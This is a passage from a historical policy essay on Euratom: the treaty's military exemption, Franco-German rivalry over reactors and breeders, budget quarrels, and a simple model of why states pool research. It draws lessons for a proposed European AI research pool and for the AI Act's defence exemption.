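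Article 25 covers inventions made outside the joint programme. States must tell the Commission about patent applications on nuclear subjects, even when the inventor objects. But a state can attach a secrecy grade to an application, which all the others must respect, and can refuse, for defence reasons, to let anyone receive or use the contents. The article creates no body to check those reasons. Under Article 26, inventors can still file for the same patent in other member states, but they need every member's consent to file outside the Community. A government that doesn't respond within six months is treated as consenting. Article 27 makes the state that asked for secrecy responsible for compensating the inventor, under its own law. This gives governments a small reason not to classify too much, but they face no such cost when they classify the results of joint research.

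Article 86 makes the Community the owner of special fissile materials, but Article 87 gives whoever holds them an unlimited right to use and consume them, subject to rules on inspection, supply and health. Any gain or loss in their value also falls on the holder. In practice, Community ownership served as a record of who held what. Ownership still mattered to the Americans, and in May 1956 Dulles's State Department told the Six that it could not cooperate substantially with a Euratom that lacked authority over fuel as complete as ownership. But Community ownership covers only material subject to inspection, so material that is no longer subject to inspection also stops being Community property.

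Inspectors check only that nobody diverts material from the use its holder has declared, so a holder who declares a military use and keeps to it breaks no rule. Article 84 forbids inspectors to treat material differently according to its intended use. It also bars them from inspecting material that is "in the course of being specially processed" for defence, or that has gone through this processing and is in a military establishment under an operational plan.

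The table follows one batch of French plutonium through these rules.

| What happens to the batch | What Euratom can do |
|---|---|
| Plutonium forms in the uranium fuel of a reactor | The operator has declared the reactor's basic technical characteristics and keeps records; inspectors can visit |
| A reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel | The Commission must approve the chemical process; inspectors check the quantity; the Community owns the plutonium |
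| It waits in a store, declared for defence | Inspection and Community ownership continue |
| A weapons plant starts to turn it into bomb parts | **Inspection ends, and Community ownership ends with it** |
| The armed forces store the weapon at a base | Nothing |
| The state dismantles the weapon and sends the plutonium to a civil reactor | On the wording of Articles 84 and 86, inspection and ownership resume |

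Shared control therefore ends only at the weapons plant. Inspectors who had followed the batch that far would know nothing about the bomb's design, but they would know how much plutonium had gone in. From the records of every reactor and reprocessing plant, they could estimate how many bombs France was able to make, which a government building its first arsenal would also want to hide. Read literally, the clause also leaves an odd gap, since finished bomb parts stored outside a military establishment would still be open to inspection.

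France later described the boundary differently. A French Sénat paper from the 1980–81 session explains that the promises of peaceful use France had made in agreements with other countries do not hinder its military programme, because France uses material free of such conditions and reserves the possibility of placing that material under no control at all. On this view, the boundary depends on the promises attached to the material, and a batch could be outside inspection long before it reached a weapons plant.

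### Hirsch and de Gaulle

Étienne Hirsch, a French federalist and disciple of Monnet, succeeded Armand as president of the Euratom Commission in 1959, when Charles de Gaulle was already president of France. On 8 December 1960, the French parliament passed a law to create and finance a nuclear strike force, according to CVCE's *Les causes de l'échec de l'Euratom*. In 1961, France was obstructing inspections at its atomic installations, and Hirsch went to see de Gaulle about it.

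Guzzetti reproduces part of the conversation as Hirsch told it. De Gaulle refused to give anyone information on national defence, least of all Euratom. Hirsch answered that the treaty expressly allowed for his request, and that the Commission had to ensure members carried the treaty out. "I didn't make this Treaty," de Gaulle said, and Hirsch replied that he hadn't either. De Gaulle said he accepted the treaty, but the situation had changed because France was now building atomic weapons on a large scale. Hirsch reported that de Gaulle afterwards asked when Hirsch's mandate would expire and immediately dictated a note that it should not be renewed.

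Hirsch was not a neutral witness, and other accounts give different reasons for the loss of his post. CVCE writes that he offended de Gaulle by personally approaching the United States, and that de Gaulle strongly objected to Euratom's supranational powers. The Historical Archives of the European Union's *Communauté européenne de l'énergie atomique. Commission* reports that the French thought his enthusiasm for Europe excessive. These explanations are broadly compatible, and the inspections probably prompted a decision that de Gaulle had other reasons to take.

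The governments appointed the Commission by common accord, so France could block Hirsch's renewal alone, and did, although the other five wanted to keep him. At the end of 1961 the French prime minister, Michel Debré, offered Hirsch's post to Pierre Chatenet, who had left the interior ministry that year because of ill health, according to dizie.eu's *Chatenet Pierre*. The governments named Chatenet in December, and he took over in January 1962.

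Hirsch seems to have had the better legal case, at least for reactors and reprocessing plants. Article 84 does not exempt a site because its plutonium will later go into a bomb. When someone opposes an inspection, the treaty also lets the Commission ask the president of the Court of Justice to order it, and the president must decide within three days. Guzzetti mentions no such request. An official might understandably hesitate to take his own government to court when that government could end his job. A single term without renewal would have removed most of that pressure.

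Guzzetti thinks the affair established that the Council would take all its important decisions unanimously. This may overstate its importance, since the treaty already required a unanimous vote on every research programme. But the affair did show the Commission's staff that the other five governments could do little for a president France wanted to remove.

### Whether there could have been a treaty without it

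The best defence of the exemption is that France would not have signed without it. French leaders repeatedly warned that the National Assembly would never ratify a treaty that made France give up its plans for nuclear weapons. They had an interest in saying so because it strengthened their bargaining position. Monnet thought France might accept such a treaty if the Americans stayed out of the argument.

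The vote of July 1956 supports the French leaders' case for the military exemption, because a purely civil Euratom would probably not have won a majority. The government had already promised deputies that the military programme could go on, and it would still have lost if 76 of its 332 supporters had changed sides. Parliament had also brought down the European Defence Community less than two years earlier, though an election in January 1956 had since changed its membership.

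But the exemption could not have been enough to attract every state with nuclear weapons. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority ruled out joining in early 1957. Elli's *A politically-tinted rationality* lists the protection of military activities among the Authority's main concerns, along with long-term supply agreements and Britain's special relationship with the United States. British officials also discussed membership with "the necessary exemptions", but objected that even then it would put Britain on an equal footing with the continental countries.

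Most of Euratom's problems had causes other than the military exemption. France's five partners had no military programmes to protect, yet their governments and electricity companies still favoured national firms. The exemption did let France treat Euratom as a source of money for its civil work. It also made inspection unequal, because France could inspect all of West Germany's nuclear sector, while the Germans could inspect only the part of France's that the French called civil. France also had less reason to care about the pool once Adenauer refused to let Euratom pay for an enrichment plant and France decided to build its own.

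### The exemption in AI law

European governments have already written similar exemptions into AI law. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) excludes AI systems in so far as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if the user is a private contractor. A company that sells a system for both civil and military purposes must comply with the Act, but the Act does not govern how an army then uses it. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which countries outside Europe can also join, excludes national defence and does not oblige states to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The EU's treaties also reserve national security to each member state. A pool under EU law, such as EFAI, would therefore start with most of the exemption that France spent a year negotiating.

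The AI Act separates civil from military by purpose, whereas Article 84 of the Euratom treaty does so by what has been done to the material and where it is. Purpose is a reasonable test for a law that mainly regulates products. The same model can help a hospital read scans and an army read satellite pictures, and regulators can check the hospital's version without asking about the army's. The test works much less well when the model itself is dangerous, for example because it is good at breaking into computers or because somebody might steal it.

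Plutonium had to pass through a weapons plant before it could become a bomb, so the negotiators could end inspection at that physical step. A general-purpose model needs no such step before military use. An intelligence analyst can summarise intercepted messages with the same model a doctor uses to summarise patient records, changing only the input and the instructions. A defence ministry may train the model further on secret data, which does resemble "special processing", but it can also use the model as it is. Counting what is in the pool doesn't help much either, since a ministry can copy the weights without removing anything.

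American officials faced a version of this problem in the 1950s. According to Skogmar, they knew that tight control of scientific information could not stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and concluded that safeguards had to depend on accounting for nuclear material. Model weights are also information, though they are easier to guard than a scientific idea because a thief needs the whole file and a lot of computing power to run it. Even so, an AI pool would be relying on control of information, which those officials had judged insufficient.

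### What an Article 84 for AI would have to say

The clause would first have to define which copies of the weights it exempted. The part of Article 84 about material in a military establishment could carry over, so that inspectors would have no access to copies that a ministry runs on its own closed network, but the part about special processing would have to be dropped. Members would also need to reverse Euratom's rule that exempt plutonium stopped being Community property, so that the pool kept its rights over exempt copies, above all the right to forbid a ministry to pass them to contractors or other countries. They would probably have to bar exempt copies from returning to the civil pool, because people can sometimes extract secret training data from a model.

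Rules for cyber capabilities would be harder to write. A model that finds a flaw in widely used software helps both those who want to repair the flaw and those who want to exploit it, so the pool cannot split this ability into civil and military parts. It would have to decide who sees the results. Under a rule like Article 24, any one of EFAI's seven governments could classify the outcome of a hacking test, and all seven would have to agree to release it. That would conflict with EFAI's promise of open science. Members could disagree more sharply over the flaws themselves, because an intelligence service may want to keep one secret for its own use while other members want the manufacturer to fix it. The clause could set a short deadline for the pool to tell the manufacturer, but some members with active intelligence services would probably not sign it.

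Staff who leave a joint laboratory take its methods with them. A government could send people with security clearance to the laboratory, bring them home to a secret programme and forbid them to tell their former colleagues what they learn there. The other members could then make the same complaint the Germans made in 1956. A waiting period between the two jobs would slow this down, but researchers are scarce and many would refuse it. Euratom only has to consult a government before an inspector's first visit, and a refusal cannot hold it up. But an inspector of AI work who might see classified material would need a security clearance, and if the host government issued it, the host could choose its inspectors.

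Such a clause could survive as a legal text for decades, as Article 84 has. Whether it would separate civilian from military AI depends on when the shared checks take place. The most promising rule is for members to test a model fully before anyone, including their own armed forces, receives a copy. The tests would then cover what the model can do, regardless of who uses it later, and inspectors would never need to enter a military site. The AI Act already works somewhat like this for the largest general-purpose models. Developers who put them on the EU market must assess serious risks, even when armies are among the customers.

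The gap would be a model that a ministry trains for itself in its own data centre and never sells. Few European governments could train a frontier model this way today. But strict civil rules would give governments and their contractors a reason to label more work as military. Members could limit this by declaring how many advanced chips their exempt sites hold without saying what the chips are for. The treaty let Euratom know something similar about French plutonium, and governments might resist declaring their chips for the same reason de Gaulle resisted.

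Only France needed the exemption in Euratom, but every member of an AI pool has armed forces that can use a language model, so each would claim an exempt sector. That would be fairer than Euratom's arrangement but would leave much more outside the pool's control. EFAI's founders could instead propose a purely civil pool, as Monnet did in January 1956. However, a government that pays for a shared model to depend less on foreign suppliers will probably want its armed forces to have it too. Euratom's inspectors could have checked a civil-only promise by counting plutonium, whereas an AI pool would have to rely on each defence ministry's word.

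## France's own programme and the technologies states kept at home

France also ran most of its civil nuclear programme outside Euratom. It did not need the military exemption to do so, because the treaty let every member run its own civil programme. France had the most to keep at home, because it was the strongest nuclear power of the Six and had started ten years before the Allies let West Germany begin. Yet it stayed in Euratom, paid its share of the budget and took Euratom money for some of its laboratories. What France shared and what it kept are useful evidence of how the strongest member of an AI pool might behave.

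### A complete national programme

The French government founded its Atomic Energy Commission, the CEA, in 1945. Kojima (2019) writes in *France's Marcoule Nuclear Site* that French nuclear research began for military purposes and turned to commercial ones later. This slightly overstates the military purpose of the early years, since the government authorised secret studies of a weapon only at the end of 1954. The CEA's first head, Raoul Dautry, had been arms minister before the war, but he also firmly supported European integration. According to Guzzetti, he proposed linking European nuclear research to industry in 1949 because he thought uranium might replace coal within twenty years.

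At Marcoule, on the Rhône, the CEA ran three gas-graphite reactors to make plutonium. In 1958 it opened a reprocessing plant there, openly named the "plutonium factory" (Schneider 2009, *Fast Breeder Reactors in France*). The state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), built six more gas-graphite reactors for power. The first, at Chinon on the Loire, produced 80 megawatts, and the last, at Bugey, produced 555.

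The gas-graphite design suited France because it ran on natural uranium, which France could mine itself, so no other country could cut off the fuel. It also made plutonium without an enrichment plant, which France did not yet have. Guzzetti thinks France chose natural uranium almost entirely to stay politically and economically independent of the United States. A purely commercial buyer would have valued both advantages much less.

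France also wanted enriched uranium and hoped the Six would pay for a plant together. After they dropped the idea, France built its own at Pierrelatte, in the south. The plant used gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium as a gas through a long series of porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often, so each barrier raises their share a little. Pierrelatte began operating in 1967 and worked almost exclusively for the military.

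The CEA had also opened a second reprocessing plant in 1966, at La Hague in Normandy. Schneider notes that the CEA's civil and military budgets each covered half the cost. By the end of Euratom's second programme, France had its own plants of both kinds that the Spaak committee had wanted the Six to share.

Europe also had a shared reprocessing plant, though Euratom did not run it. A dozen or so countries set up a company called Eurochemic under the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, a wider group of seventeen states. All of the Six joined the company individually. It built a small plant at Mol in Belgium, which handled 181 tonnes of spent fuel before it stopped in 1974. France and West Germany held the largest shares, 17 per cent each. France therefore helped pay for a small shared plant while it built a much larger one at home.

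### Why France joined and why it stayed

France mainly wanted a check on West Germany. CVCE describes a fear in Paris that the Germans, with American help, would build a nuclear programme that overtook the French one. Euratom let France see what West Germany was doing. France also hoped to draw on its partners' ores, fissile materials and investment, above all for the enrichment plant. When the plant was dropped, France lost most of the money it had expected but kept its check on West Germany.

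De Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, disliked supranational bodies but kept France in Euratom. Guzzetti guesses that he did so either out of inertia or because he thought Euratom could be useful to France if he kept it under tight control. What the CEA received gives the second guess some support. From 1959 Euratom shared the cost of the CEA's fusion research, and in 1962 it joined the CEA in building a new kind of reactor at Cadarache, in Provence. France paid 30 per cent of Euratom's research budget, so its partners paid for most of whatever Euratom spent on the CEA.

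France was less willing than Italy or the Netherlands to hand over a laboratory. The plan to transfer the research centre at Grenoble to Euratom ended without an agreement. Guzzetti gives no reason, but the transfers that succeeded suggest that members with larger programmes were more reluctant to give up their laboratories. Italy gave up Ispra, which it had almost finished building, and opponents in parliament accused the government of giving a present to foreigners. The Netherlands gave up its national centre at Petten. West Germany and France had the largest programmes, and West Germany only let Euratom build a new plutonium institute on the grounds of its national centre at Karlsruhe, which stayed German.

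Britain, whose nuclear programme was larger than any of the Six's, stayed out of Euratom. According to Elli, a country that was already a full nuclear power had to remain free to direct its national research.

### The war of the reactors

In 1955 physicists thought that about a hundred kinds of reactor were possible in theory. Ten years later electricity companies could buy two, the American light-water reactor and the French or British gas-graphite reactor. The European supporters of each type wanted the Community to back it, and the French called the quarrel the *guerre des filières*, the war of the reactor types.

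Most of Euratom's money for power stations went to American reactor designs. Between 1958 and 1967 the Commission helped fund seven stations in exchange for what it could learn from them. Six had light-water reactors, and the seventh, at Latina in Italy, had a British gas-graphite reactor. None used the French design. The French government complained that Community money, tied to the 1958 agreement with the United States, was helping American manufacturers against a European competitor. But one of the six, at Chooz in the Ardennes, was a joint French and Belgian project, so France had a stake in the American design years before it gave up its own.

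The German government objected to the same contracts for a different reason, regarding them as hidden subsidies that distorted the market. It argued that industry should take the initiative, and refused to pay more than the world price for fuel. These positions favoured light-water reactors without the government having to choose them, because German manufacturers could license them and German electricity companies wanted to buy them.

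Italy and the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) had no reactor design of their own to defend. They wanted Euratom to help them build nuclear industries quickly, with American reactors because those were the cheapest. In 1961 they opposed a proposal, supported by France and West Germany, to turn Euratom mainly towards research. France and West Germany could accept a research agency because they had industrial programmes at home, while Italy and the Benelux countries were relying on Euratom for theirs.

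Ministers were still arguing about this in 1965, and the Euratom Commission tried to stay out of it. In 1966 it wrote in its first programme for nuclear industry that neither reactor type had "a decisive advantage", which satisfied nobody and gave buyers no guidance.

France itself abandoned gas-graphite reactors, which had proved too expensive, after de Gaulle left office in 1969. EDF ordered American light-water reactors, and a French company called Framatome built them. Guzzetti adds that the weapons programme had by then reached its main objectives, so de Gaulle's successor could separate it from electricity generation. The gas-graphite reactor had been worth its extra cost partly because it made plutonium and gave France independence. When the military need became less urgent, the government had to judge the reactor as a power station, and it chose the light-water design instead.

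West Germany probably gained the most from Euratom's American contracts. In 1969 the electrical firms Siemens and AEG merged their nuclear businesses into Kraftwerk Union (KWU), which became the largest nuclear company in the Community. Using technology originally licensed from the United States, KWU competed with American firms even outside Europe.

France's best reactor was a poor product that France itself later gave up, so its partners lost little when France withheld it, and the withholding does not explain why Euratom failed. The partners did lose French orders and engineers for about ten years, when a common choice of reactor might have created a larger market for European manufacturers, though the chosen design would probably have been American.

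### Fast breeders as a test of cooperation

The fast-breeder reactor gave the Six a much better opportunity to work together. A breeder uses fast neutrons, which an ordinary reactor would slow down, and surrounds its core with a blanket of uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. It can make more fuel than it burns and can also use plutonium from ordinary power stations. In the 1950s and 1960s almost everyone in European nuclear research thought breeders were the future, but they were expensive and far from commercial use. Jules Guéron, Euratom's research director, wanted to leave established reactors to the member states and have Euratom take on breeders and fusion, which he thought were beyond any single country.

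Euratom's second programme set aside 73 million units of account for fast reactors, more than for Orgel. The most visible result was Rapsodie, a small experimental reactor at Cadarache that Euratom and the CEA agreed in 1962 to design, build and run together. It started up in January 1967 and produced heat but no electricity.

Euratom, however, was a minority partner in a French project. The CEA had begun experiments with the coolant, liquid sodium, in 1953 and had drawn up the first proposal for Rapsodie in 1958. Schneider writes that the CEA paid for most of the research on French breeders, with Euratom covering up to 35 per cent of some projects. A 1964 document in the CVCE archive records that the Euratom-CEA partnership bought 45 kilograms of plutonium from the United States in May 1963, half of what Rapsodie's first core needed, and planned to buy the rest from Britain. France had been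 separating plutonium at Marcoule since 1958 but was presumably saving it for bombs.

Meanwhile Euratom was paying for a second breeder programme at Karlsruhe, under another contract of association, which Häfele (1967) describes in *The German Fast Breeder Program*. Rapsodie tested materials for the Karlsruhe researchers, but *The Story of the European Fast Reactor Cooperation* (Marth, 1993) reports that the Karlsruhe programme had to pay a fee for this. Euratom had helped two of its members do similar work side by side, which was one of the things it was supposed to prevent.

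France and Germany both took the next step without Euratom. In 1968 the CEA started building Phénix, a 250-megawatt power station at Marcoule. The CEA paid 80 per cent of the cost and EDF paid the rest. The Germans planned a 300-megawatt station, SNR 300, with Belgian and Dutch partners, and started construction in 1973, about when Phénix went into operation. Marth writes that the consequences of the war had left Germany one plant behind.

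The Euratom Commission still hoped to build a full-size breeder of 1,000 megawatts as a Community project, and kept trying until 1969, according to *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*. The following year EDF, the German electricity company RWE and the Italian one, ENEL, began talks about building such reactors themselves. They signed a letter of intent in 1971 and a contract in December 1973, after EDF and ENEL had waited for their governments to let them join foreign companies. They planned two stations of 1,200 megawatts each:

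| | Station in France (Superphénix) | Station in Germany (SNR 2) |
|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 51% | 16% |
| RWE (Germany) | 16% | 51% |
| ENEL (Italy) | 33% | 33% |

This arrangement gave each large country control of the station on its own soil. It left out three of the Six at first and needed no unanimous vote in the Council. National interests persisted, though. RWE secured 16 per cent of the Superphénix deliveries for German suppliers, who never used their full share. KWU wanted to join the companies building Superphénix but stayed outside, partly because the French hesitated and partly because RWE did not want a single supplier for breeders.

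Enrichment developed in the same way. In the early 1970s West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands formed one enrichment company, Urenco, and France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden formed another, Eurodif. Europe thus got two shared enrichment businesses after Euratom had failed to build one. States were therefore willing to cooperate on prestigious technology, and they did so on breeders and enrichment with partners they had chosen, on terms that reflected what each contributed.

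France also had a military reason to want control of its breeders. A breeder's blanket produces plutonium of exceptional quality for weapons, and the CEA's military department was keenly interested in it. Schneider considers it clear that Phénix supplied the French weapons programme, and cites a study that dates the supply from 1978. The companies behind Superphénix always denied any military link, but the idea of using the reactor for defence worried people in Germany until France dropped the idea in 1986.

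*How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom* also treats the differences between French and German industry as an important obstacle. In France a state agency designed, built and ran the first two breeders. In Germany private manufacturers built the reactors, regional electricity companies ran the stations, and the research centre worked in support. A Community reactor would have had to fit both systems. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a related paper on French and Italian companies, concludes that integrating the nuclear sector required several other layers of integration first, and it disputes the habit of calling Euratom a failure. That is fair to the people who ran it, but the breeder programme did not achieve its stated industrial aim.

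The breeder then fell short of expectations. Superphénix produced electricity between 1986 and 1996 and delivered less than 7 per cent of its possible output over its life. SNR 2 never got beyond planning. If Euratom had built the breeder, the main effect would have been to spread the loss more evenly among the Six.

### A simple model of what states share

The reactors suggest that a state keeps a project at home if its net gain from going alone is larger than its share of the pool's net gain. The numbers below are invented to show how this works, and nobody has estimated the actual values for a reactor or AI model.

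Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 200 to the members together, so the pool gains 100. One state pays 30 per cent of the costs and receives 30 per cent of the benefits, for a net gain of 30. If it ran the project alone, it would pay the whole 100 but keep everything the project produced, including exports, jobs and any military use.

- If the project is worth 150 to the state alone, it gains 50 and stays out of the pool.
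- If the project is worth only 60 to the state alone, it would lose 40 and therefore joins.

The turning point is 130. In general, a state stays out when v − C is greater than s(V − C), where C is the cost, V is the joint value, v is the value of going alone and s is the state's share. France could expect a high v for the gas-graphite reactor because it wanted plutonium and independence, while Luxembourg could not expect a high v for any reactor.

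Uncertainty strengthens the effect. If the project worth 150 to the state alone could fail and leave nothing, it would cost the same whether it succeeded or failed.

| Chance of success | Average gain alone | Average gain through the pool | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −40 | −6 | Drop the project |
| 60% | −10 | 6 | Pool it |
| 90% | 35 | 24 | Keep it at home |

The state prefers to pool when the chance of success is between 50 and about 78 per cent, and to go alone when it is higher. A pool will therefore tend to receive uncertain work and lose it as the results improve. Breeder reactors followed this path. They had a joint contract in 1962, but France started building a breeder power station without Euratom in 1968. Guzzetti likewise says that the members entrusted Euratom with "their most uncertain projects". CVCE records that Eduardo Battaglia, an Italian vice-president of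 the European Parliament, complained in October 1966 that Euratom could not rise above national ambitions.

A state can do better still by keeping the project and having the pool pay part of the cost. Suppose the pool covers 35 of the 100, roughly the highest rate that Euratom paid for French breeder research. The state contributes 30 per cent of that sum, or 10.5, so its partners give it 24.5 and its gain rises from 50 to 74.5. If the pool pays for an identical German project on the same terms, France and Germany each come out 14 ahead, and the other four members together are 28 worse off. Those four do get access to some of the results, but the imbalance helps explain why they began to question what they were paying for.

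The members could also have kept the strong state in by giving it a larger share of the gain. In the example, pooling creates a gain of 100 and the strong state gains 50 by going alone, so the others could offer it 51 and keep 49 instead of getting nothing. But Euratom's treaty fixed the contributions in advance, and no Italian or Dutch minister would have wanted to defend a bonus for France in parliament.

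The model leaves out three important possibilities. A state can also buy the technology abroad, as France did in 1969. It can be wrong about v, as France was about gas-graphite. And the pool may get uncertain work by design, since the treaty required Euratom to complement national programmes and the Commission followed that rule when it picked Orgel. The rule might have left the pool with only the work nobody else wanted, even if its members had no national programmes to protect.

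### Mistral and the AI pool

France also has a national champion in AI, Mistral, which was worth €21 billion in September 2026 and plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year (Constantin, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, 2026). In October it presented a new model that it expects to be the strongest open one outside China (Euronews, *What to know about Mistral's new model*, 2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued the same month that Europe would get only "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models. Jarek Kutylowski, who heads the German translation company DeepL, also wants Europe to have its own models. Ursula von der Leyen disagrees and expects the gains to come from using frontier AI.

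Mensch has an obvious interest in the answer, but governments have similar reasons to agree with him. They became more receptive in June 2026, when the United States suspended access to the latest models of the American company Anthropic. Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) reports that the two countries called for European sovereignty in AI at the VivaTech fair in Paris a week after the suspension.

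A supply scare like this may not help a pool. Suppose it raises the joint value of the project in the example from 200 to 300, and the value to the state alone by its 30 per cent share of the increase, from 150 to 180. The state now gains 60 from pooling and 80 from going alone. Both gains are 30 higher than before, so the state still stays out. The scare does make some projects worthwhile that nobody would have paid for earlier, and a pool can take those on. But if it mainly makes a government want control of its own, it pushes projects out of the pool. In 1956 Suez strengthened the case for Euratom, but it also convinced France that it needed its own bomb.

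EFAI looks much as the model predicts. Its founding statement, published by the Élysée, says that Europe must also go on supporting its existing companies. This leaves companies such as Mistral with their own work and gives the pool the long-term research. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, agreed at the same Paris summit to develop computing capacity for "cutting-edge" models. Mistral will also work with BMW and Siemens on models for designing and testing vehicles. These deals resemble the 1973 breeder contract, in which companies with something to offer chose their partners for work close to the market.

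This reading of the summit has two problems. First, the French government could decide whether Euratom got the CEA's reactors because the CEA was a state agency, but it can't put Mistral, a private company, into a pool. It can only decide where public money, computing time and orders go. Second, investors pay most of the cost of Mistral's models, so France bears little of the C in the formula. As long as the investors stay, keeping the work at home is even more attractive to France than it was in the 1960s.

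EFAI's research aims may also have been chosen for their promise, rather than left over from national programmes. Some European researchers and funders think that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are inefficient and unreliable. Science|Business reports that these funders hope to overtake the Americans with a different kind of AI. If they are right, "Beyond Large Language Models" describes the most valuable work available, and France would be sharing it. Some of the work is also nearer-term, since the early priorities that MLex reported included agents.

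### What would count against the model

Because nobody can observe v, one can fit the model to almost any history by saying that v was low when a state pooled a project and high when it didn't. The model is useful only if it correctly predicts something.

It already has some difficulty with the EUROPA project. In 2026 the EU chose a consortium of that name to build an openly available frontier model in all its official languages, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. The model is to have 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a size that, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*, almost only the strongest American and Chinese developers had reached until now. The consortium is led by Domyn, an Italian company that already sells its own models. This is ordinary language-model work, close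 to the market, yet it is happening in a European project. A defender could reply that a company has little reason to pay for good Maltese or Estonian, so the EU is again doing the part that nobody else will. That reply would be convincing if the finished model were useful mainly for small languages, but not if businesses in France and Germany adopted it in place of Mistral's.

The German innovation agency SPRIND presents a smaller difficulty for the model. It runs its own competition for teams with new approaches to AI, some of them working on world models and on systems that keep learning after training. The model implies that a state should leave such distant work to the pool. But small teams are cheap, and at a low enough cost even an unlikely success is worth funding alone. A stronger test will come when one of these teams needs a very large computer. Bringing the team into EFAI would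 fit the model. If Germany pays for the computer itself while the outcome is still uncertain, the model would be missing something, perhaps that governments like to own even projects that are unlikely to succeed.

France's behaviour would be the most informative. The model predicts that France will keep its main support for language models with Mistral and resist moving it to a laboratory where it has one vote in seven. If France offered to put that money into EFAI without a controlling share, while Mistral was still raising capital easily, that would be strong evidence against the model. The same offer after Mistral had run short of money would be weak evidence, because v would already have fallen.

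If national champions determine what states pool, members without a company like Mistral, such as Luxembourg and Finland, should want EFAI to build products soon, as Italy and the Benelux countries wanted from Euratom. If those members are as content as France with long-term research, something else is determining what states pool.

If EFAI finds a method that clearly works, the model predicts that its larger members will develop it through their own companies and stop sharing the next stage, as Euratom's larger members did with breeder reactors. EFAI's founders partly intend this, because they want it to produce start-ups, so a new company in Paris or Munich would not by itself confirm the model. If the members kept jointly funding the larger, more expensive version after the method had proved itself, and let people from all seven countries work on it, that would count against the model.

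## Budgets, vetoes and fair return

Euratom had no money except what its members agreed to pay, so a government could share a project with it and still weaken it. The European Coal and Steel Community raised its own income through a levy on producers. Guzzetti explains that Euratom could not, so the six governments approved its research budget every year and paid for it in proportions fixed by the treaty. France and West Germany each paid 30 per cent, Italy 23, Belgium 9.9, the Netherlands 6.9 and Luxembourg 0.2.

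Euratom's two five-year programmes, of 215 and 425 million units of account, were small compared with what its members spent at home, so it had to choose between doing a few things properly and many things on a small scale.

Euratom divided its money among many projects. The first budget set aside 66 million for laboratories and equipment, 60 million for prototype reactors and 46.6 million for outside contracts. Another 34.4 million was for a high-flux reactor, which tests materials by bombarding them with large numbers of neutrons, and 8 million was for training and information. The second budget had 18 headings. The largest were the Ispra laboratory (75 million), fast reactors (73 million) and Orgel (57 million). Nine headings got 14 million or less for the five years, including ship propulsion, radioactive waste and new types of reactor.

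France later complained that Euratom spread its money too thinly. The nine smallest budget headings totalled 76 million, about a sixth of the programme, so cutting them would not have let Euratom match the national programmes. Some of them also funded valued work, such as that of the measurement laboratory at Geel. But 76 million was more than the 50 million that the ministers argued over in 1965.

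### One research centre in four countries

Italy agreed in July 1959 to hand over Ispra to the Joint Research Centre, but the Italian parliament took so long to ratify the agreement that Euratom began acquiring other sites as well. The agreement for Karlsruhe took effect in December 1960. Belgium signed for Geel in June 1961 and the Netherlands for Petten a month later. Each host paid part of the cost of its site.

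Guzzetti thinks that adopting national sites saved both time and money. The saving in money is plausible, but the saving in time is less clear, because Karlsruhe did not start work until 1965, Euratom's eighth year. A new centre might have taken even longer.

Similarly, Euratom had meant to build a high-flux reactor, but in 1960 it decided to use reactors that its members already had or were building. It ended up supporting two materials-testing reactors about 200 kilometres apart, one at Mol in Belgium and the other at Petten.

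Euratom struggled to recruit staff from the start. The research centre had about 1,500 people at the beginning of 1963 and planned to have 2,530 by the end of 1967. Euratom paid very well, but many researchers did not want to move abroad, partly because travel within Europe was still awkward. Above all, they doubted that Euratom had a future, and a career in a national laboratory looked safer. Gérard says Euratom's supporters accused some governments of keeping their best people at home, although he gives no numbers. The doubts about Euratom's future were partly self-fulfilling, since a centre that can't hire good scientists gives governments another reason to cut its budget.

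### Why the smaller members wanted their money back

In the common market, a government that gave way on one subject could expect its partners to give way on another. The most important of these bargains balanced French farming against German industry. Euratom covered only one industry, so its members had much less to bargain with.

Euratom's founders had expected all six countries to share in a European nuclear industry. Once France and West Germany were building their own industries, Italy and the Benelux countries asked why they should pay for research that would mainly help French and German manufacturers. They demanded a fair return, or *juste retour*, meaning that Euratom should spend roughly as much on their firms, research centres and territory as they paid in. The science policy writer Jean-Jacques Salomon, quoted by Guzzetti, compared Euratom to a marriage of convenience in which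 the bride's parents mostly want the dowry back.

France replied that it had been ahead before Euratom existed. It argued that the smaller members could fairly expect knowledge, but that contracts should go to the most experienced centres. This was probably the efficient way to spend the money, and it would also have sent much of the money to France. The weakness in the French argument is that knowledge is worth far more to a country with a reactor industry than to one without. A Dutch firm that had never built a reactor could do little with a good report from Cadarache.

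The table compares what each member owed under the second programme with what the budget set aside for the research site on its territory, in millions of units of account.

| Member | Share of the cost | Share of the 425 million | Budget for its site |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 30% | 127.5 | No site |
| West Germany | 30% | 127.5 | Karlsruhe, 28 |
| Italy | 23% | 97.8 | Ispra, 75, plus 57 for Orgel |
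| Belgium | 9.9% | 42.1 | Geel, 11 |
| Netherlands | 6.9% | 29.3 | Petten, 27.5 |
| Luxembourg | 0.2% | 0.9 | No site |

By this count Italy was getting back more than it paid, and the Netherlands nearly what it paid, yet both were among the members demanding a fair return. They presumably wanted orders for their industries and thought laboratories a poor substitute. The count also leaves out the money for fast reactors, which paid for work at Cadarache and Karlsruhe, and the 12 million for the reactor at Mol. It treats Ispra as purely Italian, although scientists from other member countries worked there. Each minister could therefore choose which spending to count so that his own country looked badly treated.

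### The quarrel of 1965

In 1964 the Euratom Commission asked to add 50 million units of account, almost 12 per cent, to the second programme's budget because prices had risen. When the Council discussed the request in May 1965, the governments sent their foreign ministers instead of the usual science ministers. Oil was very cheap, which made nuclear power hard to sell, and the ministers were soon arguing about what Euratom was for.

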